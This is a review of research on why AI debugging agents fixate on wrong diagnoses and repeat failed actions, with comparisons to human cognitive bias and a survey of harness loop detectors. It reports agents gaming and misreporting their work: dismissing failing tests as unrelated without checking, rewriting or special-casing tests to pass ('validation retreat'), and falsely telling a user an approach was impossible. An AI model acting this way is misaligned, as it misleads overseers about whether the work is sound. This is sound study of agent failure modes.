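Still, an agent's earlier work is often useful. Xie and colleagues compared robot agents that kept their full history with agents that started each retry afresh. Within three attempts, Opus 5.5 succeeded on 79% of tasks with its history and 58% without it. Agents also correct many of their mistakes. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined 119 successful runs by models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The models reached 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 of them. The correction rate is probably lower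 in unsuccessful runs.

### Misread test results

A failed test can't change an agent's diagnosis if the agent decides the failure doesn't matter. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) studied 10 coding agents that built software features in stages and tested their own work. The agent's last test failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated or the problem had existed before, but it had checked this in only 23, by running the same test on the starting code.

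Some of these dismissals were probably right. Of the stages that ended with a failing test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 52.7% of those that ended with a passing one. The agents' own tests were therefore poor evidence of whether the code worked, whether they passed or failed. But the agents skipped a simple check that could have shown which failures mattered.

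*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives examples of agents explaining such evidence away. An agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw NaN ("not a number") where the documentation required 0. It accepted the result because the older code produced it too, and stopped with more than three hours left. An agent using Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written itself, although the official specification was in its workspace.

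Existing tests can mislead an agent in the same way. In one SWEeper-Bench task, Claude Opus 5 triggered a bug that left a sidebar empty, but concluded that the empty sidebar was intended because the project's tests did not require it to update. These cases resemble the failure to update beliefs that Riddell and colleagues found in cloud diagnosis. Older models sometimes disregarded even explicit errors. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chose an action that conflicted with its history in 31% of test cases where that history contained a clearly reported error.

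Often the agent never sees a failure. In the 12 unsolved tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined, the agents' patches passed the agents' own tests and failed only the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues did not tell agents when a stage had failed the hidden tests, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

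## Why do agents repeat the same actions?

A model tends to make the same choice when it receives the same input, and a history full of similar steps or errors makes further ones more likely. An agent may also repeat a step because its context no longer contains the first attempt. Experiments support each of these explanations, though mostly on tasks simpler than debugging. How long a loop lasts also depends on the limits in the harness, which a later section covers.

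### The same input, the same choice

How strictly a model repeats itself depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical inputs should produce identical outputs.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied this in its purest form. They gave a model a C++ program and asked it to fix any bugs, then used the edited program as the next input. The model saw no earlier versions and no test results. If Cₙ is the program after n rounds and f is the model with its instructions, then:

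Cₙ₊₁ = f(Cₙ)

At temperature zero, the model always makes the same edits to the same program, so if an earlier version comes back, the model will never leave the cycle. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, although its explanation supported `l - k + 1`. In the next round it changed the line back. Such cycles were more common when the model edited one block at a time than when it rewrote the whole file.

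A debugging agent's input changes at every step because the harness adds each action and result to the context. Even so, temperature may have contributed to the loops of SWE-agent-LM-32B, the open model that repeated commands so often, which Yang and colleagues ran at temperature zero. They would have to run the same model at a higher temperature to find out.

An unchanged result doesn't always lead to repetition, either. In MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues edited records of web tasks so that an important click seemed to have no effect. In one task, an agent tried to open a chat with a second colleague, but the page still showed the chat with the first. GPT-4o responded wrongly in 38.5% of such cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 20.5%. The test was designed mainly to catch agents that assumed the click had worked and moved on, which in the chat task could send a message to the wrong person.

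### Copying earlier steps

Language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples. An agent's own history can act as those examples, even if the steps in it were bad. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in the models' attention. As a model wrote a response, it gave unusual weight to the text at the same position in its earlier responses, as one would expect if it were copying them.

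They then varied how much history the agent could see in eight sets of tasks, including mazes, web shopping and simulated household chores. With periodic clearing, they let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it to the latest round.

| Model | Average score with full history | Last six rounds only | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
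| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

On the mazes, clearing the history raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39 to 83. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds made almost no difference to its average, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing the old steps. But clearing also shortens the history, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of copying from the effect of length. GPT-4o-mini, however, did better with the full history on the household chores and the web shopping.

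In a training experiment, the researchers had a model choose two actions at the same point in a task, one from the full history and one from the recent history. They then trained it to prefer the second, without indicating which action was better. In Qwen3-8B, attention to the matching positions fell by 11%, and the average score with a full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0. Llama 3.1 8B hardly improved, and its score with a full history fell slightly.

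Copying helps an agent when its earlier approach was sound, but wastes steps when that approach was a dead end, as in Xiao and Yu's experiment. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stuck to their previous answers about equally strongly whether those answers were good or bad.

### Leaving a loop

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model escapes a loop already in its history. They ran agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and collected runs in which an agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. After checking by hand that the website was not at fault, they cut each history off at the third or sixth repetition and asked a range of models to choose the next action.

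In one history, an agent was looking for an order dated April 19, 2023. It clicked link 1492 three times, although no such link existed, and its stated reason alternated between going to page 2 and going back to page 1. A model passed the test if it noticed the repetition and tried something else, and failed if it clicked the link again without noticing.

| Model | Repeated the action again |
|---|---|
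| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% |

These are old models, and the figures don't show how often agents enter loops, because every history already contained one. The test also had no comparison histories without repetition, so a model may have clicked the link because it was copying or because it had no better idea. The scores are approximate, since a language model assigned them and agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time on a sample from the benchmark.

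Even so, long loops seem to need a further explanation. If GPT-4o had a fixed 34.5% chance of repeating the action each time, it would repeat it five more times in a row in only about one case in 200. Agents have produced much longer loops, so the chance must be far higher in some situations or must rise as the repetitions accumulate. If copying causes the loops, the chance should rise, but the published rates combine histories with three and six repetitions, so they don't show whether it does.

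### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model makes more mistakes when its history contains mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones to vary the share of errors without changing the history's length or format.

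They then measured accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error couldn't lower the score just by carrying forward into later totals.

Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect even with a long history, as long as it was correct, but their accuracy also fell when it contained errors. Showing a smaller model only its most recent turns reduced the problem. Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the context.

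Models that reason before they answer did much better. The accuracy of the Qwen3 "thinking" models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helped. The second explanation would not apply to every debugging agent. Pi, an open-source coding harness described by Woolford and Suzuki (2026) in *Wait...what was I doing?*, sends earlier reasoning back to the model.

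Self-conditioning makes errors more likely, but not necessarily the same error. To see how it might affect agents, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, which tests general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in the shopping tasks of WebShop and 48% in the household tasks of ALFWorld. These are rough estimates based on descriptions of repeated mistakes, and they don't show what caused the mistakes. *The Cost of Failure* made a more direct comparison and found that failed actions in the history lowered success by only a few points.

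### Lost records

Removing old steps can reduce copying, but it can also remove the record of what the agent has tried or decided. When the context fills up, many harnesses replace the older history with something shorter, which is called compaction. Woolford and Suzuki cite users who complain that agents redo finished work and return to rejected approaches after compaction.

They studied a related failure in a single coding session. The user wanted to copy text from a terminal and paste it cleanly, and an agent using Qwen3.8-27B worked out how to intercept Pi's copy function. The harness compacted the history before the agent wrote the code. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

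The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. Without compaction, the agent carried out its original plan in all 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 35 runs after Pi's default summary, and in 24 of 35 under a method that kept all its visible messages and let it search the old history. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent followed the plan in none of 20 runs after Pi's default summary. Every summary described the session as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function.

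This is good evidence that compaction caused the agent to lose its plan, though it comes from one session. The researchers didn't measure repeated fixes, but an agent that loses a decision this way can probably also lose track of which fixes have failed.

Summaries can also cause repetition by getting the history wrong. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes an agent whose summary presented an old database failure as current, although a later test had passed, so the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in its summary, and 22 of those entries had no support in any earlier output. The paper traced only failed runs, so its figures don't show how often an unsupported entry leads to failure.

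*CompAct-Bench* (2026) notes that compaction can also change the meaning of the information it keeps. For example, a summary may state a guess as fact or make a finished step look unfinished. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that if a summary keeps a diagnosis without the observations behind it, the agent can't re-examine the evidence when a test later contradicts the diagnosis.

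An agent therefore needs enough history to remember its failures, but not so much that it keeps repeating old mistakes. *EarthVerse* (2026) tested this balance with agents that analyse scientific data. Keeping a long but limited history scored 13.66 points higher than aggressive compression and 5.27 points higher than keeping everything. Agents with too little history had to find the same files again, while those with the full history reused rejected hypotheses and outdated numbers in later calculations. The best amount of history for debugging may be different.

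### Uninformative error messages

An agent may also repeat an action because the error message doesn't help it choose another. A message such as "command failed" rules out very little, so a small variation on the same command may look as promising as any other action. This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture for debugging agents.

Xie and colleagues' robot experiment provides indirect support, since agents succeeded far more often on a retry when they were given the hidden cause of the last failure. But the researchers compared success rates, not how often the agents repeated themselves, and few error messages explain the cause so fully. Even informative messages don't always prevent loops. GPT-4 was shown its syntax errors on the Django task and still made 28 of them, and the agent that read "sudo: not found" misunderstood it, although the message was quite specific.

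### Overwriting a correct fix

An agent that keeps editing can destroy a good fix. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' edits with the developers' patches. They use "coherence collapse" to describe runs in which an agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. They report that this happened in 39.7% of one class of failures on SWE-bench Verified, not of all failures.

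The analysis covers seven models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, all using the SWE-agent harness. Between them, they failed 1,934 of 3,500 attempts, a total that follows from their solve rates. The researchers had enough data to classify 1,607 of those failures. In 914, the agent had found and edited at least half of the functions that the developers changed, but its patch was still wrong. Coherence collapse accounted for 363 of these runs:

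| Denominator | Runs | Share with coherence collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in which the agent edited the right functions | 914 | 39.7% |
| All failures that the researchers could classify | 1,607 | 22.6% |
| All failures | 1,934 | About 19% |

Of the 363 runs, 266 were cases of "confused thrashing", in which the agent edited the right file at least three times but none of those edits survived in the final patch. These cases may include retry loops, but also agents that tried three different ideas and had good reason to drop each one.

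In the other 97 runs, the agent made an edit that shared more than half of its tokens with the developers' patch, then later overwrote or damaged that edit. Five of these edits were identical to the patch, 25 were nearly identical, and 66 matched it only in part. All five identical edits passed the benchmark's tests when the researchers resubmitted them. The agent clearly destroyed a correct fix in only these five runs, but it may have done so in others where the fix looked different from the developers' version.

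Long contexts don't seem to explain why agents overwrite good edits, since the chance of overwriting a nearly correct fix hardly changed with run length. Coherence collapse did rise, from 21.7% of the shortest quarter of runs to 63.7% of the longest, but almost all of the increase came from thrashing. Thrashing is more common in longer runs partly because its definition requires three edits, which take time.

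The classification is reasonably reliable. A second researcher labelled 100 of the failures as coherence collapse, a logical error or something else, and the agreement had a kappa of 0.80. However, the 914 runs in the class don't all fit its definition neatly, since the researchers later assigned 161 of them to a category for editing the wrong function in the right file.

### Repairing code that works

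An agent without a reliable test has to judge a fix by reading the code, and models often see bugs in code that works. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured the damage this can do. They took 20 programming-contest problems, with 40 submitted programs for each, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repair the programs over and over. After each round, they ran hidden tests and calculated two rates:

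repair rate α = P(correct after the edit | incorrect before)

damage rate β = P(incorrect after the edit | correct before)

The table shows per-round rates at temperature zero for programs that were correct at the start. The repair rate covers the later rounds in which such a program had become incorrect.

| Model and method | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one block at a time | 6.2% | 29.3% |
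| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen, one block at a time | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% |

If a share q of the programs is incorrect, another round fixes qα of them and breaks (1 − q)β. It therefore improves the total only if:

q > β / (α + β)

At Gemini's rates for editing one block at a time, another round would help only if more than about 83% of the programs were incorrect. Whole-file editing was less destructive. When Gemini used it on programs that were incorrect at the start, the repair rate of 10.1% exceeded the damage rate of 7.3%. At a temperature of 0.7, both rates for whole-file editing were below 2%.

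The researchers also looked for the source of the false alarms and found a pattern of activity inside Qwen that was stronger when the model judged a program to be buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, which left the correct programs intact but the buggy ones unfixed. This suggests that the model relies on the same internal signal when it detects real bugs and when it raises false alarms.

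These rates would probably be much lower for a current debugging agent. Both models are small and had neither test results nor a description of what the program should do. Even a skilled programmer would struggle to recognise some bugs under those conditions. The result is most relevant to an agent that has lost its history or one that reviews another agent's work without running it.

### Changing the test

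When a test keeps failing, an agent that can edit the test can also make it pass by changing the expected result or removing the check. Or it can special-case the test by writing code that returns the right answer only for the test's inputs. Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes rewrite a test to suit a faulty patch, which they call "validation retreat".

Repeated failure may make an agent more likely to change or special-case the test, because that may start to look easier than repairing the code. But a few examples can't establish this. Researchers would need to give an agent the same task with different numbers of earlier failures and compare how often it changed or special-cased the test. They would also need to separate improper changes from legitimate ones, since an agent that finds a mistake in its own test should correct it.

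Agents can also dismiss or discard evidence without first failing many times. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent fixing a machine-learning function that sometimes returned rows of zeros instead of probabilities. The agent edited the code and ran a script to check the result. Some rows still contained only zeros, but the agent concluded that the bug was fixed, deleted the script and submitted its patch. Zhang and colleagues mention only one edit and one check, so repeated failure doesn't explain the mistake. The agent may have misread the output, and deleting a temporary script is normal tidying.

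Solve rates on SWE-bench Verified can't show how often agents change tests. Hidden tests determine the score, so an agent gains nothing by weakening a visible test, and the run looks like any other failure.

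## How does this compare with human misdiagnosis?

People also get stuck on wrong diagnoses, often in ways that resemble the failures of debugging agents. Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people hold on to first impressions and familiar methods, and other researchers have described similar errors in hospitals, control rooms and software companies. This work suggests remedies worth testing on agents, although similar behaviour can have different causes, and remedies that sound sensible have had mixed results even in people.

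### Anchoring and mental set

People anchor easily, even on a number that is obviously arbitrary. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel gave 10 and 45% when it gave 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

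People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little. This experiment is closer to debugging than the wheel experiment, because an agent's anchor is often its own early conclusion.

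Mental set is the tendency to keep using a familiar method when a better one is available. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with arithmetic problems about water jars. Suppose three jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 20. One method is to fill the 49-unit jar, pour off 23 units and then pour off 3 units twice. A shorter one is to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. People who had just solved several problems by the long method tended to use it again. In one group of first-year college students, about three-quarters of the solutions to the first two problems that allowed either method used the long one.

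Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice with the long method worsened performance. When Luchins warned participants "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). But a later paper on these experiments, quoted by Psychology Software Tools, describes most attempts to prevent or weaken the set as ineffective.

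The long method still gives the right answer in the example above, so mental set can waste effort without any false belief. Mental set becomes an obstacle when the old method stops working. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, and the solver has to notice that filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units is enough.

### Premature closure and fixation errors

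In medicine, premature closure means that a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. Cognitive problems contributed to 74% of the errors and organisational problems, such as poor communication, to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Liu and colleagues likewise attributed more of the agents' failures to flawed reasoning than to missing knowledge, although they used different categories.

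Every case in the medical study was an error, so the figures can't show how often doctors stop early and turn out to be right. The reviewers knew that each diagnosis had been wrong. AHRQ PSNet's *Possible, Probable, Sure, Wrong*, a case commentary from a US health agency, warns about hindsight bias in medical diagnosis, where the right answer seems more obvious once people know the outcome than it was at the time. The same problem can affect labels on agent trajectories, such as those in Riddell and colleagues' study.

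De Keyser and Woods studied a different kind of error in people who run complex systems, such as power plants. In a fixation error, a person keeps a wrong assessment or plan despite opportunities to revise it. The first assessment usually fits the information available at that point, and the error lies in failing to change it as new evidence arrives. This is almost exactly what misdiagnosis fixation means for an agent. De Keyser and Woods described three patterns in 1990:

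- "This and nothing else": the person sticks to one explanation or strategy, and may repeat an action or recheck the same reading several times without results.
- "Everything but that": the person jumps between many explanations and never considers the correct one.
- "Everything is OK": the person explains away signs that something is wrong.

Agents have shown all three behaviors. One issued 183 failed text replacements on the same file, others switched blindly between strategies, and many dismissed a failing test as unrelated to their work.

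*On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) describes a fatal example from anaesthesia. A healthy man needed a breathing tube through his nose for oral surgery. Once it was in place, the team had difficulty getting air into his lungs and blamed bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. They did not consider that the tube might have kinked, and the man died from lack of oxygen. Ortega and Nasrullah call this a "this and only this" error. Their account mentions no specific finding that contradicted bronchospasm, so the case also fits the definition of premature closure.

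Writers often use these terms loosely. Ortega and Nasrullah note that some people call fixation errors "anchoring" or "tunnel vision", and *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020) defines anchoring as a focus on a single facet of a case. The table distinguishes the terms with invented debugging examples and includes confirmation bias, which means giving too much credit to evidence that supports an initial theory.

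| Term | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The first clue gets too much weight | A programmer keeps suspecting the first file in the stack trace, though other clues point elsewhere |
| Mental set | A familiar method displaces a better one | A programmer clears the cache because that fixed the last three bugs |
| Premature closure | The search for alternatives stops too soon | A programmer finds one plausible cause and checks no others |
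| Confirmation bias | Supporting evidence gets too much credit | A programmer trusts the one log line that fits the theory and doubts the rest |
| Fixation error | The assessment survives evidence against it | A programmer keeps patching a function after the log shows that it never ran |

### First hypotheses about a bug

Programmers' first ideas about a bug are usually wrong, at least before they have seen the code. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) asked 20 developers to write down their hypotheses while debugging three small web programs. The developers came from a graduate software engineering course and had a median of two years' industry experience. They received information in stages, so the researchers could record their ideas before they could test and discard them. The table covers the 20 sessions in which the developers had no extra help.

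| What the developers had | Hypotheses so far | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and the running program | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| The source code and documentation | 35 | 9 (26%) |
| The ability to edit and run the code | 38 | 15 (39%) |

The developers listed a median of two hypotheses per bug, even though the researchers encouraged them to list as many as they could. Those who had a correct hypothesis early had about five times the odds of fixing the bug. But in six of the 20 failed sessions, the developer had identified the cause by the second stage and still couldn't write a working fix. So for people too, a failed fix doesn't necessarily mean the diagnosis was wrong.

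Alaboudi and LaToza also watched recordings of three developers working on their own projects. One was building a face-detection program with OpenCV, a library for processing images, and got an error when he compiled it. He first blamed the code that printed text. He then spent about 20 minutes trying suggestions from the web, such as looking for typos and using a different compiler. Two viewers of his live stream suggested that he had linked the library incorrectly. He searched for "link to openCv" and fixed the problem.

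Experienced programmers rarely test hypotheses in the formal way textbooks describe. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed 12 professionals on 17 debugging tasks, mostly in code from the developers' own work or personal projects. None of the developers stated a formal hypothesis. They voiced loose speculations, many too vague to test, and used them to decide what to look at next. On average, they spent 57% of their time working out how the system behaved and 13% writing a fix.

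One developer in the study thought of four possible causes for a bug but put off checking them, "just to try to not to jump to conclusions". The developer instead worked through the program layer by layer and eventually traced the bug to a single operator. In ZooKeeper-3769, by contrast, the agent chose what to search for based on its first guess, and the search failed.

In nine of the 17 tasks, the developer tried a fix and then went back to investigating, which shows that a failed first fix is a normal part of professional debugging. The developers didn't necessarily abandon the diagnosis each time, since they may only have needed more detail. They also tried to learn no more about the code than they had to, because understanding a large system takes so long. An agent that reads only a few files before it commits to a cause is doing the same thing, and this is often efficient.

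### Fixation in everyday programming

In *A Tale from the Trenches*, Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for cognitive biases in ordinary development work. They watched ten developers at a US startup for up to an hour each and recorded 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or running a program. They judged which actions showed a bias and which the developer later had to undo, redo or discard.

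The researchers found some form of bias in 953 actions, or 46%. Developers later reversed 80% of the biased actions, compared with 31% of the rest. The most common category was fixation, in which people anchored on an initial assumption and did not adjust enough to new or contradictory information. It included 477 actions, and developers reversed 428 of them.

One developer fixated on a wrong diagnosis and fell into something close to a retry loop. His query returned nothing, and he thought he had the syntax wrong, but his programming environment had stopped working, so no change to the query could have helped. He tried five variations before he noticed, then restarted the environment and had to try all five again. The researchers counted 91 reversed actions that resulted from his belief about the syntax, and these took almost 12 minutes.

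These percentages are less reliable than they look. The researchers had to infer bias from what people did and said, and they may have been more likely to see it in unsuccessful actions. Some reversals are also harmless, as when a programmer removes a temporary print statement. But counting reversals leaves out biased actions that nobody undoes, so *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which studied programmers working with language models, treats reversals as a lower bound. The startup study covered all kinds of programming, and only about a quarter of the actions involved debugging.

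### Remedies tested in people

Researchers have been better at finding biases in programmers than at correcting them. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) reviewed 65 studies of 37 biases and found proposed remedies for only six.

Teaching people about anchoring can weaken it. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, worked with 410 developers in seven countries. They asked some whether they had written more than one line of code per hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200. Everyone then estimated their actual rate. The researchers measured the effect of the number in the question with a version of Cohen's d that limits the influence of extreme answers:

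d = (average estimate after the high number − average estimate after the low number) / standard deviation

The overall effect size was very large, at 1.19. Among developers who had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on cognitive biases, it was 0.72. After the high number, developers who hadn't attended the workshop gave a median estimate of 100 lines per hour, compared with 30 for those who had. After the low number, the median was 10 in both groups. The researchers did not assign people to the workshop at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also tested people immediately afterwards, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts.

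Medical trials of ways to reduce diagnostic error have given mixed results. Some tested deliberate reflection, in which a doctor slows down and re-examines a first impression. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases. Sherbino, however, trained medical students to recognise situations where intuition might mislead them and found no reduction in errors on computer-based cases.

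Checklists have a similar record. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, found four studies of checklists. Two reported more accurate diagnoses in cardiology, but a symptom checklist did no better than usual care.

A checklist's contents seem to matter more than the reminder to think again. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* reports a randomised experiment in which some participants had to write down alternative diagnoses and others also received a list of possibilities. The instruction alone did not improve accuracy, and the list helped only when it included the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy tended to be lower than with no help, though the difference was not statistically significant. Using a list also took more time.

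Alaboudi and LaToza found something similar in debugging. In some sessions they gave developers two hypotheses, and in others two possible locations for the fault. In both kinds of session, the wrong option came before the right one.

| Help given | Sessions that ended with a fix |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Two possible locations | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Two possible hypotheses | 16 of 20 (80%) |

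The paper describes developers with the hypotheses as six times more likely to succeed, but that figure compares odds (successes per failure), adjusted for experience and task difficulty. The raw success rates, 80% against 55%, give a better sense of the benefit. The locations had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because the programs had at most 45 lines to search.

In both experiments the researchers knew the answer, so they could put it on the list. A team facing a new bug doesn't know the cause, but a list of causes of similar past bugs might include it.

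A second person can suggest a new hypothesis without already knowing the answer, as the two viewers did for the OpenCV developer. Research on operators of complex systems suggests that breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh view. That conclusion comes from observing how people recovered, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Ortega and Nasrullah also recommend a second opinion and advise teams not to repeat actions that keep giving the same result, but they don't report testing either suggestion.

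### Similar behaviour, different causes

A debugging agent doesn't get tired or worry about its reputation, but that doesn't necessarily make it less prone to these errors than a person. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the biases they studied, including anchoring, don't come from motives such as wishful thinking, since people made severe errors even when they were paid to be accurate.

Attachment to one's own work is a more plausible difference between developers and agents. Chattopadhyay and colleagues classified 77 actions as developers favouring things they had made or already had, and the developers later reversed 65 of them. Xiao and Yu found no sign of this attachment in agents when they labelled identical work as either the agent's own or another assistant's, though they could have missed a small effect.

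Mental set also differs from the copying seen in agents. Luchins's participants repeated a method that had just worked several times, which is usually a good policy. Agents also repeat steps that have just failed, apparently because those steps are in the context. The developer with the broken environment kept trying variations too, but each was a new test of his theory about the syntax. These different causes call for different remedies, since a harness can delete failed attempts from an agent's context but a person can't forget them on request.

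The word "anchoring" covers different situations. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information, so any influence it has on an estimate is an error. The first document in Xiao and Yu's experiment was real evidence, as a bug report usually is, so an agent should give it some weight. Calling an agent's behaviour "anchoring" also does little to explain it, because psychologists disagree about why people anchor. Shepperd and colleagues list three explanations: people treat the anchor as a hint, they start from it and adjust too little, or it brings related memories to mind.

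In one respect, agents are easier to study than people, because a researcher can restart an agent from the same point many times and change a single line of its context, as in several experiments described in earlier sections. Nobody can rerun the operation in which the anaesthesia team blamed bronchospasm. The best evidence about why agents persist with a wrong diagnosis therefore comes from experiments on agents, and human research is more useful as a source of ideas to test.

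The human and agent rates are not comparable. The developers in Alaboudi and LaToza's study got 11% of their first hypotheses right without seeing any code, while the agents in DistDebug-Bench had the full source and could search it. For a fair comparison, programmers and agents would need the same bugs, tools and time.

Remedies that work for people may not work for agents, or vice versa. Asking people to write down alternative diagnoses did not make them more accurate, whereas Xiao and Yu's instruction to search for contrary evidence helped some models and made another less accurate. A second opinion may also work differently, because a colleague who joins late has not spent an hour on the wrong theory, while a reviewer agent that starts from the first agent's notes may adopt the theory in them.

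## Can software detect that an agent is looping?

A few lines of code can detect an agent that repeats exactly the same action, and several current harnesses include such a check. Fixation on a wrong diagnosis is much harder to detect, because an agent can try many different edits without questioning the diagnosis. A second language model can read the trajectory and look for fixation, but this takes more computation, and the second model also makes mistakes.

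### Exact matching

The simplest loop detectors compare hashes. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and different texts almost never do, so a detector can compare steps without comparing their full text. For step t, the hash is:

hₜ = H(tool, arguments)

The detector signals a loop when the current hash has occurred at least R times in the last W steps. The invented trajectory below illustrates this with R = 3 and W = 6, using letters for the hashes.

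| Step | Action | Result | Hash of the call | Hash of the call and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 3 fail | A | A1 |
| 2 | Edit the filter | Saved | B | B1 |
| 3 | Run the tests | 2 fail | A | A2 |
| 4 | Make a different edit | Saved | C | C1 |
| 5 | Run the tests | 1 fails | A | A3 |
| 6 | Read the filter's file | Contents | D | D1 |
| 7 | Read the filter's file | Same contents | D | D1 |
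| 8 | Read the filter's file | Same contents | D | D1 |

At step 5, hash A occurs for the third time and the detector signals a loop. This is a false alarm, since the agent has cut the number of failing tests from three to one. If the detector hashes the result along with the call, the three test runs get different hashes and the detector doesn't signal a loop. Both versions signal a loop at step 8, when the agent reads an unchanged file for the third time.

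*DeLoop* reports that 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new on tool-use tasks built from coding problems. A detector that ignored results would have counted all of those calls as repetition.

But hashing the result can make a detector miss real loops. A test program may report "1 failed in 0.41s" and then "1 failed in 0.43s", which gives two different hashes for the same failure. An earlier version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, avoided this by ignoring details such as running times and process numbers. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, warns that its detector also misses a loop if the model puts a new timestamp in the arguments of each call. Developers can choose which arguments the detector compares.

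### Detectors in current harnesses

Harnesses differ in what they compare and how much repetition they allow. The coding agent Crush defines its rule in the source file *loop_detection.go*. OpenHands describes its rule in its documentation, as does OpenClaw in *Tool-loop detection*. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, counts consecutive identical calls, and koda-core, the code behind another agent, copies its threshold of five.

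| Harness | What has to match | When the harness signals a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Crush | Tool, arguments and result | More than 5 times in the last 10 steps |
| OpenHands | Tool, arguments, written reasoning and result | 4 times, or 3 if the action keeps causing errors |
| OpenClaw | Tool and arguments | 3 times in a row, with a forced stop at 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Tool and arguments | 5 times in a row |

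Crush's rule has a blind spot. If an agent alternates strictly between two steps, each hash appears exactly five times in any ten steps, so the count never exceeds five. A detector can catch this by looking for a repeating block of steps. In a cycle of length p, each hash matches the one p steps earlier:

hₜ = hₜ₋ₚ

With p = 1 the agent repeats a single step, and with p = 2 it alternates between two. OpenHands has a separate rule for alternation, which signals a loop after six cycles. It also checks for an agent that sends three messages in a row without meaningful progress.

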